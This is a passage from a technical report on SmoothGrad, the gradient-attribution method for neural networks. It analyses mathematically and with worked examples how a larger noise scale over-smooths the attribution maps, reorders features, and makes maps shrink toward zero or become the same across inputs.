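# Over-smoothing in SmoothGrad: what happens to gradient attributions as the noise level grows

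## What does SmoothGrad compute, and what does its noise level set?

SmoothGrad is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes how sensitive the network's output is to every input feature at each copy, and averages the results. Users usually view the average as a heatmap, where bright pixels represent large values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *SmoothGrad* (2017), and researchers still use it. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies it to pixel-by-pixel influence maps of training images.

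The user chooses how much noise to add. With very little noise, the heatmap keeps the erratic speckle that SmoothGrad is meant to remove. Over-smoothing occurs when the noise is so high that the method averages gradients from inputs that barely resemble the original, and the heatmap no longer shows which features mattered to the prediction.

### The raw gradient and its speckle

A neural network classifier takes an input x of d numbers, called features. Each feature is the brightness of one colour channel at one pixel in a colour photograph, or the entry in one column in a table. For each class c, the network computes a score f_c(x), called the logit, and a final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, P_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k). Below, f without a subscript is the logit of the class being explained, usually the one the network predicted.

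An attribution assigns each feature a number meant to express how much it mattered to one prediction. The simplest choice is the raw gradient, the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_i of the model's score f at the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative changes the score a lot. For colour images, they used the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three channels. Computing the whole map took one backward pass through the network.

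The choice of logit over probability matters because the derivative of P_c includes the derivatives of all the other classes' logits. It also shrinks towards zero as P_c approaches 1, so a very confident prediction would get a nearly empty map. Logits have a milder version of this problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still receive a gradient near zero if f is flat around x.

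Raw-gradient heatmaps of photographs look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background, partly because taking a derivative amplifies small, rapid variations. Suppose that as one pixel's value runs from 0 to 1, the logit climbs steadily by 1, with an added ripple of amplitude 0.01 that repeats every 0.01. The ripple is irrelevant to the prediction, but its slope swings between about −6.3 and +6.3, while the slope of the climb is 1, so the derivative at any given point mostly reflects the ripple. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that, in general, taking the gradient amplifies the parts of f that oscillate quickly as the pixel values change.

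Networks have plenty of such ripple, partly because most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, max(0, a), which makes f piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. To study how these jumps add up with depth, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, fed 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2 into untrained ReLU networks with 200 units per layer and plotted the derivative at each. The derivative drifted with one hidden layer but looked like white noise with 24. Under their assumptions, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L for a plain network with L layers, and it falls much more slowly in residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. The analysis covers networks only at initialisation, and the researchers expect training to reduce the effect. Max-pooling layers, which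 keep only the largest value in each small window, also contribute. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces much of the high-frequency content in trained networks' gradients to max-pooling, since replacing it with average-pooling removed a good deal of that content.

It is harder to say whether the speckle is really noise. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists both the hypothesis that the maps are faithful, with scattered pixels really driving the decision, and the hypothesis that the speckle is meaningless local variation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) lean towards faithfulness in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed curves in place of ReLU, and smoother curves gave less fine-grained raw gradients on all the image datasets they tried. This evidence suggests that the speckle is a property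 of the function the network learned. If so, averaging removes something true about the model at x, and is justified only if the removed part is of no use to the person reading the map.

### The 2017 observation and the algorithm

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured instead that the gradient's value at exactly one image is partly accidental, so a local average should be more informative. To support this, they took an image x and a single noise image ε, with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each pixel. They moved in a straight line from x to x + ε and recorded the partial derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel. A human could not tell the start of the path from its end, and the network classified every image on it correctly. The three derivatives still varied widely, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient.

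An exact average over a neighbourhood in so many dimensions is out of reach, so the method samples:

1. Choose a noise scale σ and a number of samples n.
2. Make a noisy copy of the input by adding to each feature an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the gradient of f at that copy, for the same class as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n gradients, and average them feature by feature.

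The SmoothGrad map is (1/n) Σ_j ∇f(x + σz_j), where each z_j is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. When σ = 0, it is the raw gradient. As n grows, it approaches the expected SmoothGrad map, S_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + σz)].

The number of samples, n, affects only the sampling noise, which is the random error from averaging finitely many noisy gradients. This error shrinks as 1/√n, the rate that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites for SmoothGrad. With 50 samples, the error is about 14% of the spread of a single noisy gradient. With 100 samples, which take twice the computation, it is 10%. The noise scale, σ, determines the map that their average converges to. If σ is too large, increasing n only gives a more precise estimate of an over-smoothed map.

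Descriptions of SmoothGrad differ on when to take absolute values. The 2017 formula averages signed derivatives, and its inventors took absolute values when they drew heatmaps for photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign. Sarpong and Commey take the absolute value of each derivative before averaging. A feature whose derivative is +1 at half of the copies and −1 at the other half gets 0 from the signed average and 1 from the absolute one, so large noise can affect the two versions very differently. In this report, S_σ(x) always means the signed average.

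Because networks take inputs on different scales, Smilkov and colleagues reported the noise level, σ / (x_max − x_min), as a percentage. A noise level of 15% means σ = 0.15 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and σ of about 38 for values between 0 and 255. The value of σ also depends on whether the range is the image's own or that of the whole scale. At 15%, a foggy photograph with values only between 0.3 and 0.7 gets σ = 0.06 with the image's range and 0.15 with the full range.

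### Where the 10–20% rule comes from

Smilkov and colleagues tested the method on two networks: Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They drew maps at several noise levels for five ImageNet photographs of gazelles, averaging 50 samples per map, and for five digits, averaging 100. From the Inception maps, they judged that 10–20% noise best balanced sharpness with preserving the structure of the image, but said the ideal level depends on the input. In a separate comparison at 10% noise, they saw little change beyond 50 samples.

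The researchers made all of these judgements by eye, and acknowledged this, explaining that nobody had a ground truth against which to score a map. They also looked through a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients, with the largest gains for objects on a uniform background. But coherence to a human viewer is weak evidence about the network, since a map can look more like the object for reasons unrelated to how the network classified it. The study also didn't derive why noise should help, as *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) pointed out.

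So the 10–20% rule that many users adopted is based on one network and a few images. Its range is also wide enough that two people who follow it may get noticeably different explanations of the same prediction. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution maps respond to their settings, compared maps at σ = 0.2 with maps at 0.1 and 0.3 and found large differences for ordinary networks and smaller ones for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations.

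### How far away the noisy copies are

For an input with many features, such as an image, nearly all the noisy copies lie at about the same distance from x, and almost none lie close to it, whereas with one or two features they cluster around x. The squared distance from x to a noisy copy is σ²(z₁² + … + z_d²). Each term z_i² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), which is small relative to d when d is large. The distance is therefore close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 regardless of the number of features.

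Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels, which makes d = 268,203 and √d about 518. With pixel values scaled to [0,1] and σ = 0.15, the noisy copies lie at a distance of about 78 from the original, give or take 0.1. In practice none lands within 70. The samples sit on a thin shell, and a "wider neighbourhood" means a shell with a larger radius; SmoothGrad never looks at the gradients of images much closer to x than that. For scale, the diagonal of the cube of all possible images is 518 long, so the noise level is also the shell's radius as a share of that diagonal. (Clipping the noisy values back into [0,1] would shorten the distance somewhat.)

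By the same arithmetic, a noise image with standard deviation 0.01 on this pixel scale is about 5 long, while noise of 10–20% produces shells with radii between 52 and 104. The 2017 observation that derivatives fluctuate wildly within a distance of 5 is a good argument for averaging, but it doesn't show that the average should reach ten or twenty times as far. Smilkov and colleagues checked that the network's classification stayed the same along the short path, but they report no such check for the copies they averaged.

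A radius of 78 is less destructive than it sounds because it adds up small changes in a great many directions. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the copies spread by only σ. Noise with σ = 0.15 moves the average brightness of 10,000 pixels by about 0.0015, but it moves the difference between two adjacent pixels by about 0.21, enough to hide most fine texture. This is why a person can still recognise a photograph with 15% noise. How much a given σ disturbs a classifier depends on which of these kinds of pattern the classifier relies on, so it can't be determined from the noise level as a percentage of the pixel range alone.

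### Blurred heatmaps and graph networks

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient over noisy copies of the input. The resulting over-smoothing is easy to confuse with blurring a finished heatmap, which mixes the values of neighbouring pixels within one map. SmoothGrad's averaging doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so it works just as well on tabular data, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. A linear model shows the difference. Its gradient is w at every input, so SmoothGrad returns w at every noise level, while a blur mixes neighbouring entries of w. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour write that noise removes high frequencies, and they specify that these frequencies run along the values of a pixel, not across the picture.

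*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) smoothed finished attribution maps with a Gaussian kernel, which markedly improved localisation for some methods and took a fraction of the computation SmoothGrad needs. On one test, however, the scores fell because attribution leaked into neighbouring regions of the image.

The distinction is harder to see in the maps themselves. Max-pooling sends the gradient back only to the largest value in each window. Noise can change which value is largest, so the gradient can land in a slightly different place for each noisy copy. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) describe this for a weather-forecasting network in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, and argue that attention layers can shift gradients in a similar way. Averaging the displaced maps point by point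 then spreads the attributions across space. The result looks blurred, but the blur comes from changes in the network's gradient, and its extent depends on the model and the input.

The term "over-smoothing" can also cause confusion because it has a different meaning for graph neural networks. These networks compute a vector for each node of a graph, and every layer mixes a node's vector with those of its neighbours. After many layers the vectors can become nearly identical, so the network can no longer distinguish the nodes. This defect in the model grows with depth and can hurt its predictions, whereas over-smoothing in SmoothGrad degrades only the explanation and leaves the model and its predictions unchanged.

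SmoothGrad needs a σ large enough to average out fluctuations in the derivative caused by changes in the input too small to see, but small enough that the gradients at the noisy copies are still relevant to the prediction at x. The problem is to find that upper limit for a given model and input, and to determine what happens to the map above it.

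## What does a wider average do to the gradient?

SmoothGrad returns the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, and a larger σ means more smoothing. The same map contains the slopes of the best linear fit to the network's output over the noisy copies. It is also the raw gradient after a filter that weakens the fastest variations most. All three descriptions are exact for the expected map S_σ(x), which has no sampling noise.

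### The gradient of a smoothed model

Define the smoothed model as f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)], the average logit over all noisy copies of x. Moving x by a small amount h along feature i moves every noisy copy by the same amount. With e_i as the unit step along feature i,

[f_σ(x + h·e_i) − f_σ(x)] / h = E{[f(x + h·e_i + σz) − f(x + σz)] / h}.

As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes ∂f_σ/∂x_i. The right side becomes the average of ∂f/∂x_i over the noisy copies, which is entry i of the SmoothGrad map. So S_σ(x) = ∇f_σ(x). The argument requires f to have no jumps and its slopes not to grow too quickly. ReLU networks meet both conditions, and their corners don't affect the average because a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly on one.

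Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove this identity and describe SmoothGrad as the raw gradient of a different model. A single ReLU unit shows how much that model can differ from the original. For f(x) = max(0, x − 0.5) at a pixel value of x = 0.4, the unit is off and the raw gradient is 0. The slope of the smoothed model is the probability that noise switches the unit on, Φ(−0.1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This slope is 0.02 at σ = 0.05, 0.16 at σ = 0.1 and 0.31 at σ = 0.2, so the attribution almost doubles between the two ends of the 10–20% rule. It correctly describes the smoothed model, whose output rises at x = 0.4, but a small change there doesn't affect the network's own output.

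Averaging can raise the slope at a particular input, but it can never produce a slope steeper than the steepest one in f. Averaging twice is equivalent to averaging once with more noise. Noise of scale 0.3 followed by independent noise of scale 0.4 has a total scale of 0.5, because the squares of the scales add. The map at σ = 0.5 is therefore an average of many maps at σ = 0.3, taken at inputs scattered around x with scale 0.4.

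*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) derives the same identity from the rule for differentiating a convolution and extends it to other noise distributions. In this version, the weights in the average determine which smoothed model the map describes. If the user reweights the samples, the sampling distribution affects only how quickly the estimate converges.

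A wider average also makes the map change more slowly from one input to the next. If the gradient of f is never longer than L, the map changes by at most L/σ per unit of distance. Ye and Farnia (2024) state this for a training loss averaged over noise in the weights in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, and the same argument works for noise in the input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) give a bound half as large for SmoothGrad in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, but f(x) = |x| violates it. The gradient of this function has length 1, so their bound would be 0.5/σ, but its SmoothGrad map, 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at x = 0. For functions whose values stay between −F and F, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound of 2F/σ², so doubling σ divides the bound by four.

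These researchers treat the slower change as a benefit, because it makes maps harder to manipulate with tiny changes to the input. But the map also holds less information specific to x. However, the L/σ bound guarantees little for images. Two maps can never differ by more than 2L, so the bound is only informative for inputs less than 2σ apart. At σ = 0.15 on Inception-sized images, that distance is 0.3, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.06% of the pixel range in each color value.

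Ye and Farnia also show that the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the raw gradient is at most Λσ√d, where σ√d is the typical distance from x to a noisy copy and Λ depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices. This limit grows with σ, but the actual distance may not. For a linear model, the distance is zero at every σ. A limit of this form requires an activation function without corners, because just above the corner of a ReLU unit the raw gradient is 1 and the smoothed gradient can be close to 0.5, even when σ is tiny.

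*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* defines the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of a network and of its smoothed version, summed over the training data. It estimates the gap indirectly, from how much a method changes the average spatial frequency of heatmaps for 1,000 images. SmoothGrad lowered this average by about 27% on a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The drop was about 3% for the same architecture with a smooth activation function, about 6% for a pretrained ResNet-50, and under 1% for a vision transformer. These differences suggest that the gap depends heavily on the network. The measure is crude, though, since two heatmaps can have the same mix of fine and coarse detail and still highlight different pixels.

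### The slope of a linear fit

The SmoothGrad map can also be written without any gradients of the network. Let p be the density of Gaussian noise with scale σ, and write the smoothed model as f_σ(x) = ∫ f(a) p(a − x) da. Here x appears only in the density, whose derivative with respect to x is p(a − x)(a − x)/σ². Differentiating under the integral gives

S_σ(x) = σ⁻² E[f(a)(a − x)] = σ⁻² cov(a, f(a)), with a drawn from N(x, σ²I).

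The second equality holds because a − x averages to zero. Statisticians call this result Stein's lemma. According to *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), the formula gives the gradient of the smoothed model whenever f(a)² has a finite average, so f can have jumps. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents it as a way to estimate gradients when those of f are unavailable. It notes that the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but biased for that of the original. SmoothGrad is biased in the same way when used to estimate the raw gradient.

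In this form, a feature gets a large attribution if, across all the noisy copies, the output tends to be higher when that feature is higher. The network's behaviour at x has no special weight. A copy equal to x would contribute nothing to the covariance, since a − x would be zero.

Gaussian noise is also as likely to produce x + u as x − u, so only the differences f(x + u) − f(x − u) affect the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that the averaged gradient therefore does not capture any part of f that is symmetric around x. If a pixel already has its best value for the predicted class, and the score falls equally whether the pixel gets brighter or darker, its attribution is zero at every σ, however steeply the score falls.

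The covariance formula is also the solution to a regression problem. Fit a linear function b + w·(a − x) to the network's output over the noisy copies by choosing b and w to minimise

E[(f(a) − b − w·(a − x))²].

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] = f_σ(x). Doing the same for w gives E[(a − x)(a − x)ᵀ]w = E[f(a)(a − x)]. The matrix on the left is σ²I, so w = σ⁻² cov(a, f(a)), which is the SmoothGrad map. At x, the fitted function equals f_σ(x), which can differ from the network's output f(x).

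This regression links SmoothGrad to LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on many perturbed copies of an input, giving more weight to copies near the original. Agarwal and colleagues define a continuous version, C-LIME, which uses Gaussian noise, weights all samples equally and fits a linear model with no complexity penalty. Their Theorem 1 states that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same explanation in expectation. It also covers correlated noise with any invertible covariance matrix Σ, for which both methods return Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

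The theorem as stated covers any function, but it fails for functions with jumps. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the average gradient is zero too. C-LIME can still find a slope, because the output changes from one region to the next. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME's default implementation, which first sorts feature values into bins. Adding a squared penalty of strength λ on the slopes only shrinks all the attributions by the same factor, preserving their order, because the covariance is then divided by σ² + λ instead of σ².

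Agarwal and colleagues tested the agreement between SmoothGrad and a LIME-style explanation on small neural networks trained on simulated data with two features, company bankruptcy records with 15 and online shopping sessions with 11. With σ = 1, the average distance between the two explanations fell as the number of samples grew, and they matched closely with about 100 samples. On the bankruptcy data, they converged faster with smaller σ. The researchers had rescaled the features of both real datasets to a standard deviation of 1, so the methods agreed even though the noise was as wide as the variation across the whole dataset. A match between the two is therefore no evidence that σ is small enough, since over-smoothing affects both in the same way.

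### Why fast variation fades first

Treating f as a sum of waves along the feature values and working out what SmoothGrad does to each wave helps show which features lose their attributions first. Neither derivation shows this directly.

Take a wave sin(ωx) along a single feature, where the frequency ω is in radians per unit of the feature's value, so the wave repeats every 2π/ω. Its derivative is ω cos(ωx), so differentiation multiplies the wave's size by ω. Averaging over the noise then gives

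E[ω cos(ω(x + σz))] = ω e^(−σ²ω²/2) cos(ωx).

This follows from expanding the cosine of the sum. The sin(ωσz) term averages to zero by symmetry, and the average of cos(ωσz) is e^(−σ²ω²/2). The factor ω amplifies fast waves, but the exponential suppresses them. Their product is largest at ω = 1/σ, so raising σ shifts the map's emphasis towards slower waves.

Mehrpanah and colleagues state both effects as theorems in their spectral study. Taking the gradient acts as a high-pass filter, and adding noise to the input acts as a low-pass filter. The low-pass theorem covers any noise distribution with a density, because the factor for any such distribution approaches zero at high frequencies. Together, the two filters leave a band of intermediate frequencies. Their paper uses frequency in cycles per unit, ν = ω/2π, so the Gaussian factor above becomes e^(−2π²σ²ν²).

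Gaussian noise produces this steady fading, but some other distributions do not. With uniform noise between −r and r, for example, the factor is sin(ωr)/(ωr), which is negative for some values of ωr, so a wave's contribution to the attribution can change sign as the noise gets wider.

The formula also implies that a little noise is enough to remove very fast ripple. In the earlier example of a ripple on a steady climb, σ = 0.005, or 0.5% of the pixel range, cuts the ripple's largest slope from 6.3 to about 0.05 and leaves the climb's slope at 1. At σ = 0.15, among waves of equal amplitude, the one that contributes most to the smoothed gradient repeats every 2πσ ≈ 0.94, nearly the whole pixel range. A 15% noise level therefore also suppresses variation much slower than the ripple, some of which may matter to the prediction.

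For a wave that depends on many features at once, sin(w·x), the exponential becomes e^(−σ²‖w‖²/2), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. The gradient entries for these features all shrink by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. The factor is closer to 1 when the wave depends on many features with small weights. Suppose the output oscillates with a single pixel's brightness and repeats every 0.1. At σ = 0.15, the factor is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which effectively removes the wave. If the output oscillates with the average brightness of 10,000 pixels, with the same period, the factor is 0.996. The factor is the same for a checkerboard contrast, which adds half of the pixels and subtracts the other half with weights of the same size. Fine spatial patterns can therefore survive the averaging if enough pixels contribute to them.

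The frequency account has a weakness at large σ. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that f has a Fourier transform, an exact decomposition into waves, and justify this by limiting the analysis to small neighbourhoods of x. However, over-smoothing happens in large neighbourhoods, and a ReLU network's output can keep growing far from x. The formulas for individual waves are exact, but a sum of waves may describe the whole network poorly there. The smoothed-model identity and Stein's lemma don't require f to have a Fourier transform.

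### How two features can swap places

Let f(x₁, x₂) = sin(4x₁) + sin(x₂), and explain the output at the origin. The raw gradient is (4, 1). Applying the single-wave formula to each feature gives

S₁ = 4e^(−8σ²) and S₂ = e^(−σ²/2).

| σ | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Larger attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | x₁ |
| 0.25 | 2.43 | 0.97 | x₁ |
| 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.91 | equal |
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.61 | x₂ |

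The attributions of x₁ and x₂ are equal when 4 = e^(7.5σ²), which gives σ ≈ 0.43. At σ = 1, x₁ has almost no attribution, while x₂ still has 61% of its original value, so their order reverses long before the whole map fades. The two values differ again once σ is slightly above 0.43, so their equality there does not show what the map tends to as σ grows without bound.

Both orders are defensible. A very small increase in x₁ raises the output four times as much as the same increase in x₂. But as x₁ increases further, the output peaks after an increase of about 0.39 and then falls, while increasing x₂ keeps raising the output up to an increase of about 1.57. A user interested in larger changes might reasonably prefer the second order.

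The near-zero attribution to x₁ at σ = 1 is harder to defend. Over the noisy copies, sin(4x₁) has a variance of 0.50 and sin(x₂) 0.43, so x₁ causes slightly more than half of the variation in the output. It gets almost no attribution because sin(4x₁) rises and falls several times over the range of the noisy copies, which leaves almost no linear trend. The overall linear fit also gets worse, accounting for 87% of the output's variance at σ = 0.25 but only 39% at σ = 1.

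A reversal also needs the right starting point. Suppose two features contribute separate waves with amplitudes A₁ and A₂ and frequencies ω₁ > ω₂. At the origin, their attributions are equal when

σ² = 2 ln(A₁ω₁ / A₂ω₂) / (ω₁² − ω₂²).

This has a positive solution only if the faster feature has the larger raw gradient, A₁ω₁ > A₂ω₂. If the slower feature has the larger raw gradient, more noise increases the ratio of its attribution to the faster feature's. For example, reducing the first term of the example to 0.2 sin(4x₁) gives a raw gradient of (0.8, 1), and x₂ then has the larger attribution at every σ.

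Mehrpanah and colleagues claim a similar reversal for SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages squared gradients. They consider two pixels with equal total contributions at different frequencies, and argue that the higher-frequency pixel ranks first at small σ and second at large σ. Their argument relies on a formula that depends on f only through its power spectrum, which gives the strength of each wave but not its position. Such a formula would produce the same map for every input, so it can't hold in general. It also fails for the two sine waves, whose averaged squared gradients are 8(1 + e^(−32σ²)) and (1 + e^(−2σ²))/2. The first never falls below 8 and the second never exceeds 1, so their order never changes. The reversal does occur in the signed average that defines S_σ(x).

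The σ at which two features swap also depends on the input. Away from the origin, the attributions in the example are 4 cos(4x₁)e^(−8σ²) and cos(x₂)e^(−σ²/2). At x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0, the raw gradient is (1.45, 1), and the order reverses at σ ≈ 0.22 rather than at 0.43 as at the origin. With σ = 0.3, SmoothGrad therefore preserves the raw gradient's order at the origin but reverses it at (0.3, 0).

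## When do the attributions become equal, and when do they not?

In the two-sine example, the attributions were equal at a single noise scale and then moved apart again. For some models, all features end up with the same attribution at large σ and stay equal as σ grows further. This doesn't happen for many other models, but two different effects of heavy noise are easy to mistake for it.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, appear to come closest to the claim in print. They define an explanation's sensitivity as the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a chosen distance. An explanation that returns the same map for every input has zero sensitivity, the best possible score, but is useless. They warn that lowering sensitivity may push an explanation towards this "vacuous constant explanation". Their map is constant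 across inputs, but its entries can still differ from each other. For example, it could always give 5 to income and 1 to age.

Three outcomes therefore need separate treatment:

- **Vanishing:** all entries of the map shrink to zero.
- **Constant across inputs:** every input receives the same map.
- **Equal across features:** all features of one input receive the same value.

If all the entries of an attribution map approach zero, they trivially become equal. The ratios between entries show whether the map has changed in any way other than shrinking. Derivations below without a named source were done for this report, using the smoothed-model and covariance formulas.

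### When the map vanishes

Suppose the values of f lie in an interval of width R. The covariance formula gives S_σ(x) = σ⁻² cov(a, f(a)), where a is a noisy copy of x. For any direction u of length 1, the component of the map along u is cov(u·a, f(a))/σ². A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of u·a is σ, and that of f(a) is at most R/2, so the component is at most R/(2σ). With u pointing along the map itself, this becomes

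‖S_σ(x)‖ ≤ R/(2σ).

When the output is a probability, R = 1. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.15, the attribution map then has Euclidean length at most 3.3, and the root-mean-square entry is at most 0.0064 across the 268,203 entries of an Inception-sized image. Multiplying σ by ten divides both limits by ten.

The logits of a plain ReLU network can keep growing without limit as the input moves away from the original. Logits are bounded if the network applies layer normalisation just before its final linear layer, as many vision transformers do. Layer normalisation rescales a vector of k numbers to mean 0 and variance 1, which fixes its length at about √k. A logit computed from this vector with weights v stays within ‖v‖√k of a constant, so the SmoothGrad map has length at most ‖v‖√k/σ. This one layer can therefore make two classifiers with similar accuracy behave quite differently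 at large σ.

Rescaling the inputs has a similar effect. Ye and Farnia study a version of SmoothGrad that rescales each noisy copy to a length of at most C, a constant. They show that the logits are then at most C times the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. They also prove that a measure of how strongly the map depends on individual training examples falls to zero as σ grows, which they present as greater stability. But if the gradient includes the rescaling step, the bound above applies and the map vanishes. Two maps that shrink to zero must approach each other whatever they highlight, so this limit isn't evidence that two trained networks agree on which features matter.

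An attribution map can also shrink toward zero while the ratios between its attributions stay the same. For example, f = Φ(3x₁ + x₂) is a simple model of a probability, and averaging it over the noise gives f_σ = Φ((3x₁ + x₂)/√(1 + 10σ²)). At the origin, the attributions are (1.20, 0.40) at σ = 0, (0.36, 0.12) at σ = 1 and (0.038, 0.013) at σ = 10. They shrink by a factor of more than 30, but the first is always three times the second. Agarwal and colleagues state a property of this kind, which they call proportionality, only for linear models. Their proof uses only the chain rule, and it works for any function of a single weighted sum of the features.

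In this example the ratio is also the same for every input, but this is not true of all vanishing maps. For f = sin(x₁) + sin(x₂), the map is e^(−σ²/2)(cos x₁, cos x₂). The ratio of its entries is 1 to 0.54 at (0, 1) and 0.54 to 1 at (1, 0), at every σ. The exact map keeps the ratio between the raw gradient's entries as it shrinks towards zero, although a map estimated from finitely many samples would soon lose it in sampling noise.

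The bound R/(2σ) does not cover the version of SmoothGrad that takes absolute values before averaging. Sarpong and Commey point out that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model, so the covariance formula doesn't apply to it. For f = sin(x), whose output stays between −1 and 1, the signed average approaches 0 as σ grows, but the average of |cos(x + σz)| approaches 2/π ≈ 0.64.

### When every input gets the same map

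The SmoothGrad maps at two inputs x and y average the same gradients with different weights. Their difference is

S_σ(x) − S_σ(y) = ∫ ∇f(a) [p(a − x) − p(a − y)] da,

where p is the density of the noise. If the gradient of f is never longer than L, the difference is at most L times the integral of |p(a − x) − p(a − y)|. Two Gaussians with the same spread differ only along the line that joins their centres, so this integral depends only on the distance D between x and y. It equals 2[2Φ(D/2σ) − 1], which is at most √(2/π)·D/σ. Therefore

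‖S_σ(x) − S_σ(y)‖ ≤ √(2/π)·L·D/σ ≈ 0.80·L·D/σ.

For any two fixed inputs, the right side goes to zero as σ grows, so their maps become the same in the limit. The argument only requires the gradient to have a bounded norm, so it also covers the version with absolute values.

Agarwal and colleagues' Theorem 2 is the same bound with 1/2 in place of √(2/π), and the earlier example of |x| violates it. The proof loses a factor of two when it replaces the integral of |p(a − x) − p(a − y)| with the total variation distance between the two Gaussians, which is half that integral. It then uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the distance by D/(2σ). Restoring the factor gives L·D/σ, which Ye and Farnia derive another way. The constant √(2/π) is the smallest that works for every f, because |x| attains it at zero. The corrected bound, like the original, doesn't depend on the number of features.

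Attributions need not become equal if the gradient is unbounded. For f = x₁x₂, the gradient (x₂, x₁) grows without limit. Noise adds zero on average to each entry, so SmoothGrad returns (x₂, x₁) at every σ, and different inputs keep different maps. Smoothing also leaves the gradient of any other quadratic model unchanged. For f = x³, the attribution is 3x² + 3σ², which grows with σ instead of settling.

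#### How much noise this takes

Like the L/σ bound, this one guarantees little for photographs. If the colour values of two Inception-sized images differ by 0.3 in root mean square, σ would have to be about 1,240 times the pixel range to guarantee that their maps differ by at most a tenth of L. But the bound covers the worst case, and real maps can become similar at a much smaller σ.

How soon the attributions become equal depends on what the network's units respond to. A ReLU unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in input space. Noise of scale σ moves a noisy copy of the input across a boundary at distance D with probability Φ(−D/σ), because only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters.

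For the earlier single-pixel unit, max(0, x₁ − 0.5), an image with x₁ = 0.6 and one with x₁ = 0.4 are each 0.1 from the boundary. The pixel's attributions in the two images are 1 and 0 without noise, 0.75 and 0.25 at σ = 0.15, and 0.54 and 0.46 at σ = 1. If the unit instead computes max(0, m − 0.5), where m is the average of all 268,203 colour values, images with m = 0.6 and m = 0.4 are each about 52 from the boundary. Even at σ = 10, noise almost never moves a noisy copy across the boundary, so the unit stays on for the bright image and off for the dark one. A network can contain both kinds of unit, and its map then loses information about single pixels at a much lower noise level than it loses information about overall brightness.

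*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) offers some indirect evidence from trained networks. Its experiments rebuilt models from their explanations, including SmoothGrad maps, for MNIST digits and for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The rebuilt models performed no worse with SmoothGrad than with raw gradients, at values of σ that were large relative to the standard deviation of the data. The paper predicts that performance would eventually fall as σ increases. If the maps had been nearly the same for every input, they would have been of little use for rebuilding the model, so they probably still varied between inputs at those settings. This doesn't show that any one map was a good explanation of its input.

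#### Whether a less sensitive map is a worse one

Yeh and colleagues argue that some smoothing can make a map less sensitive and more faithful. They perturb the input at random and define infidelity as the average squared difference between the actual change in the output and the change predicted from the map. Their theorem bounds the infidelity of the smoothed map at x by C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the original maps at the noisy copies. Here C₂ is at most 1, and C₁ is small when f responds to perturbations at the noisy copies in nearly the same way as at x. The paper's condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2, is too weak, because the factor is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4.

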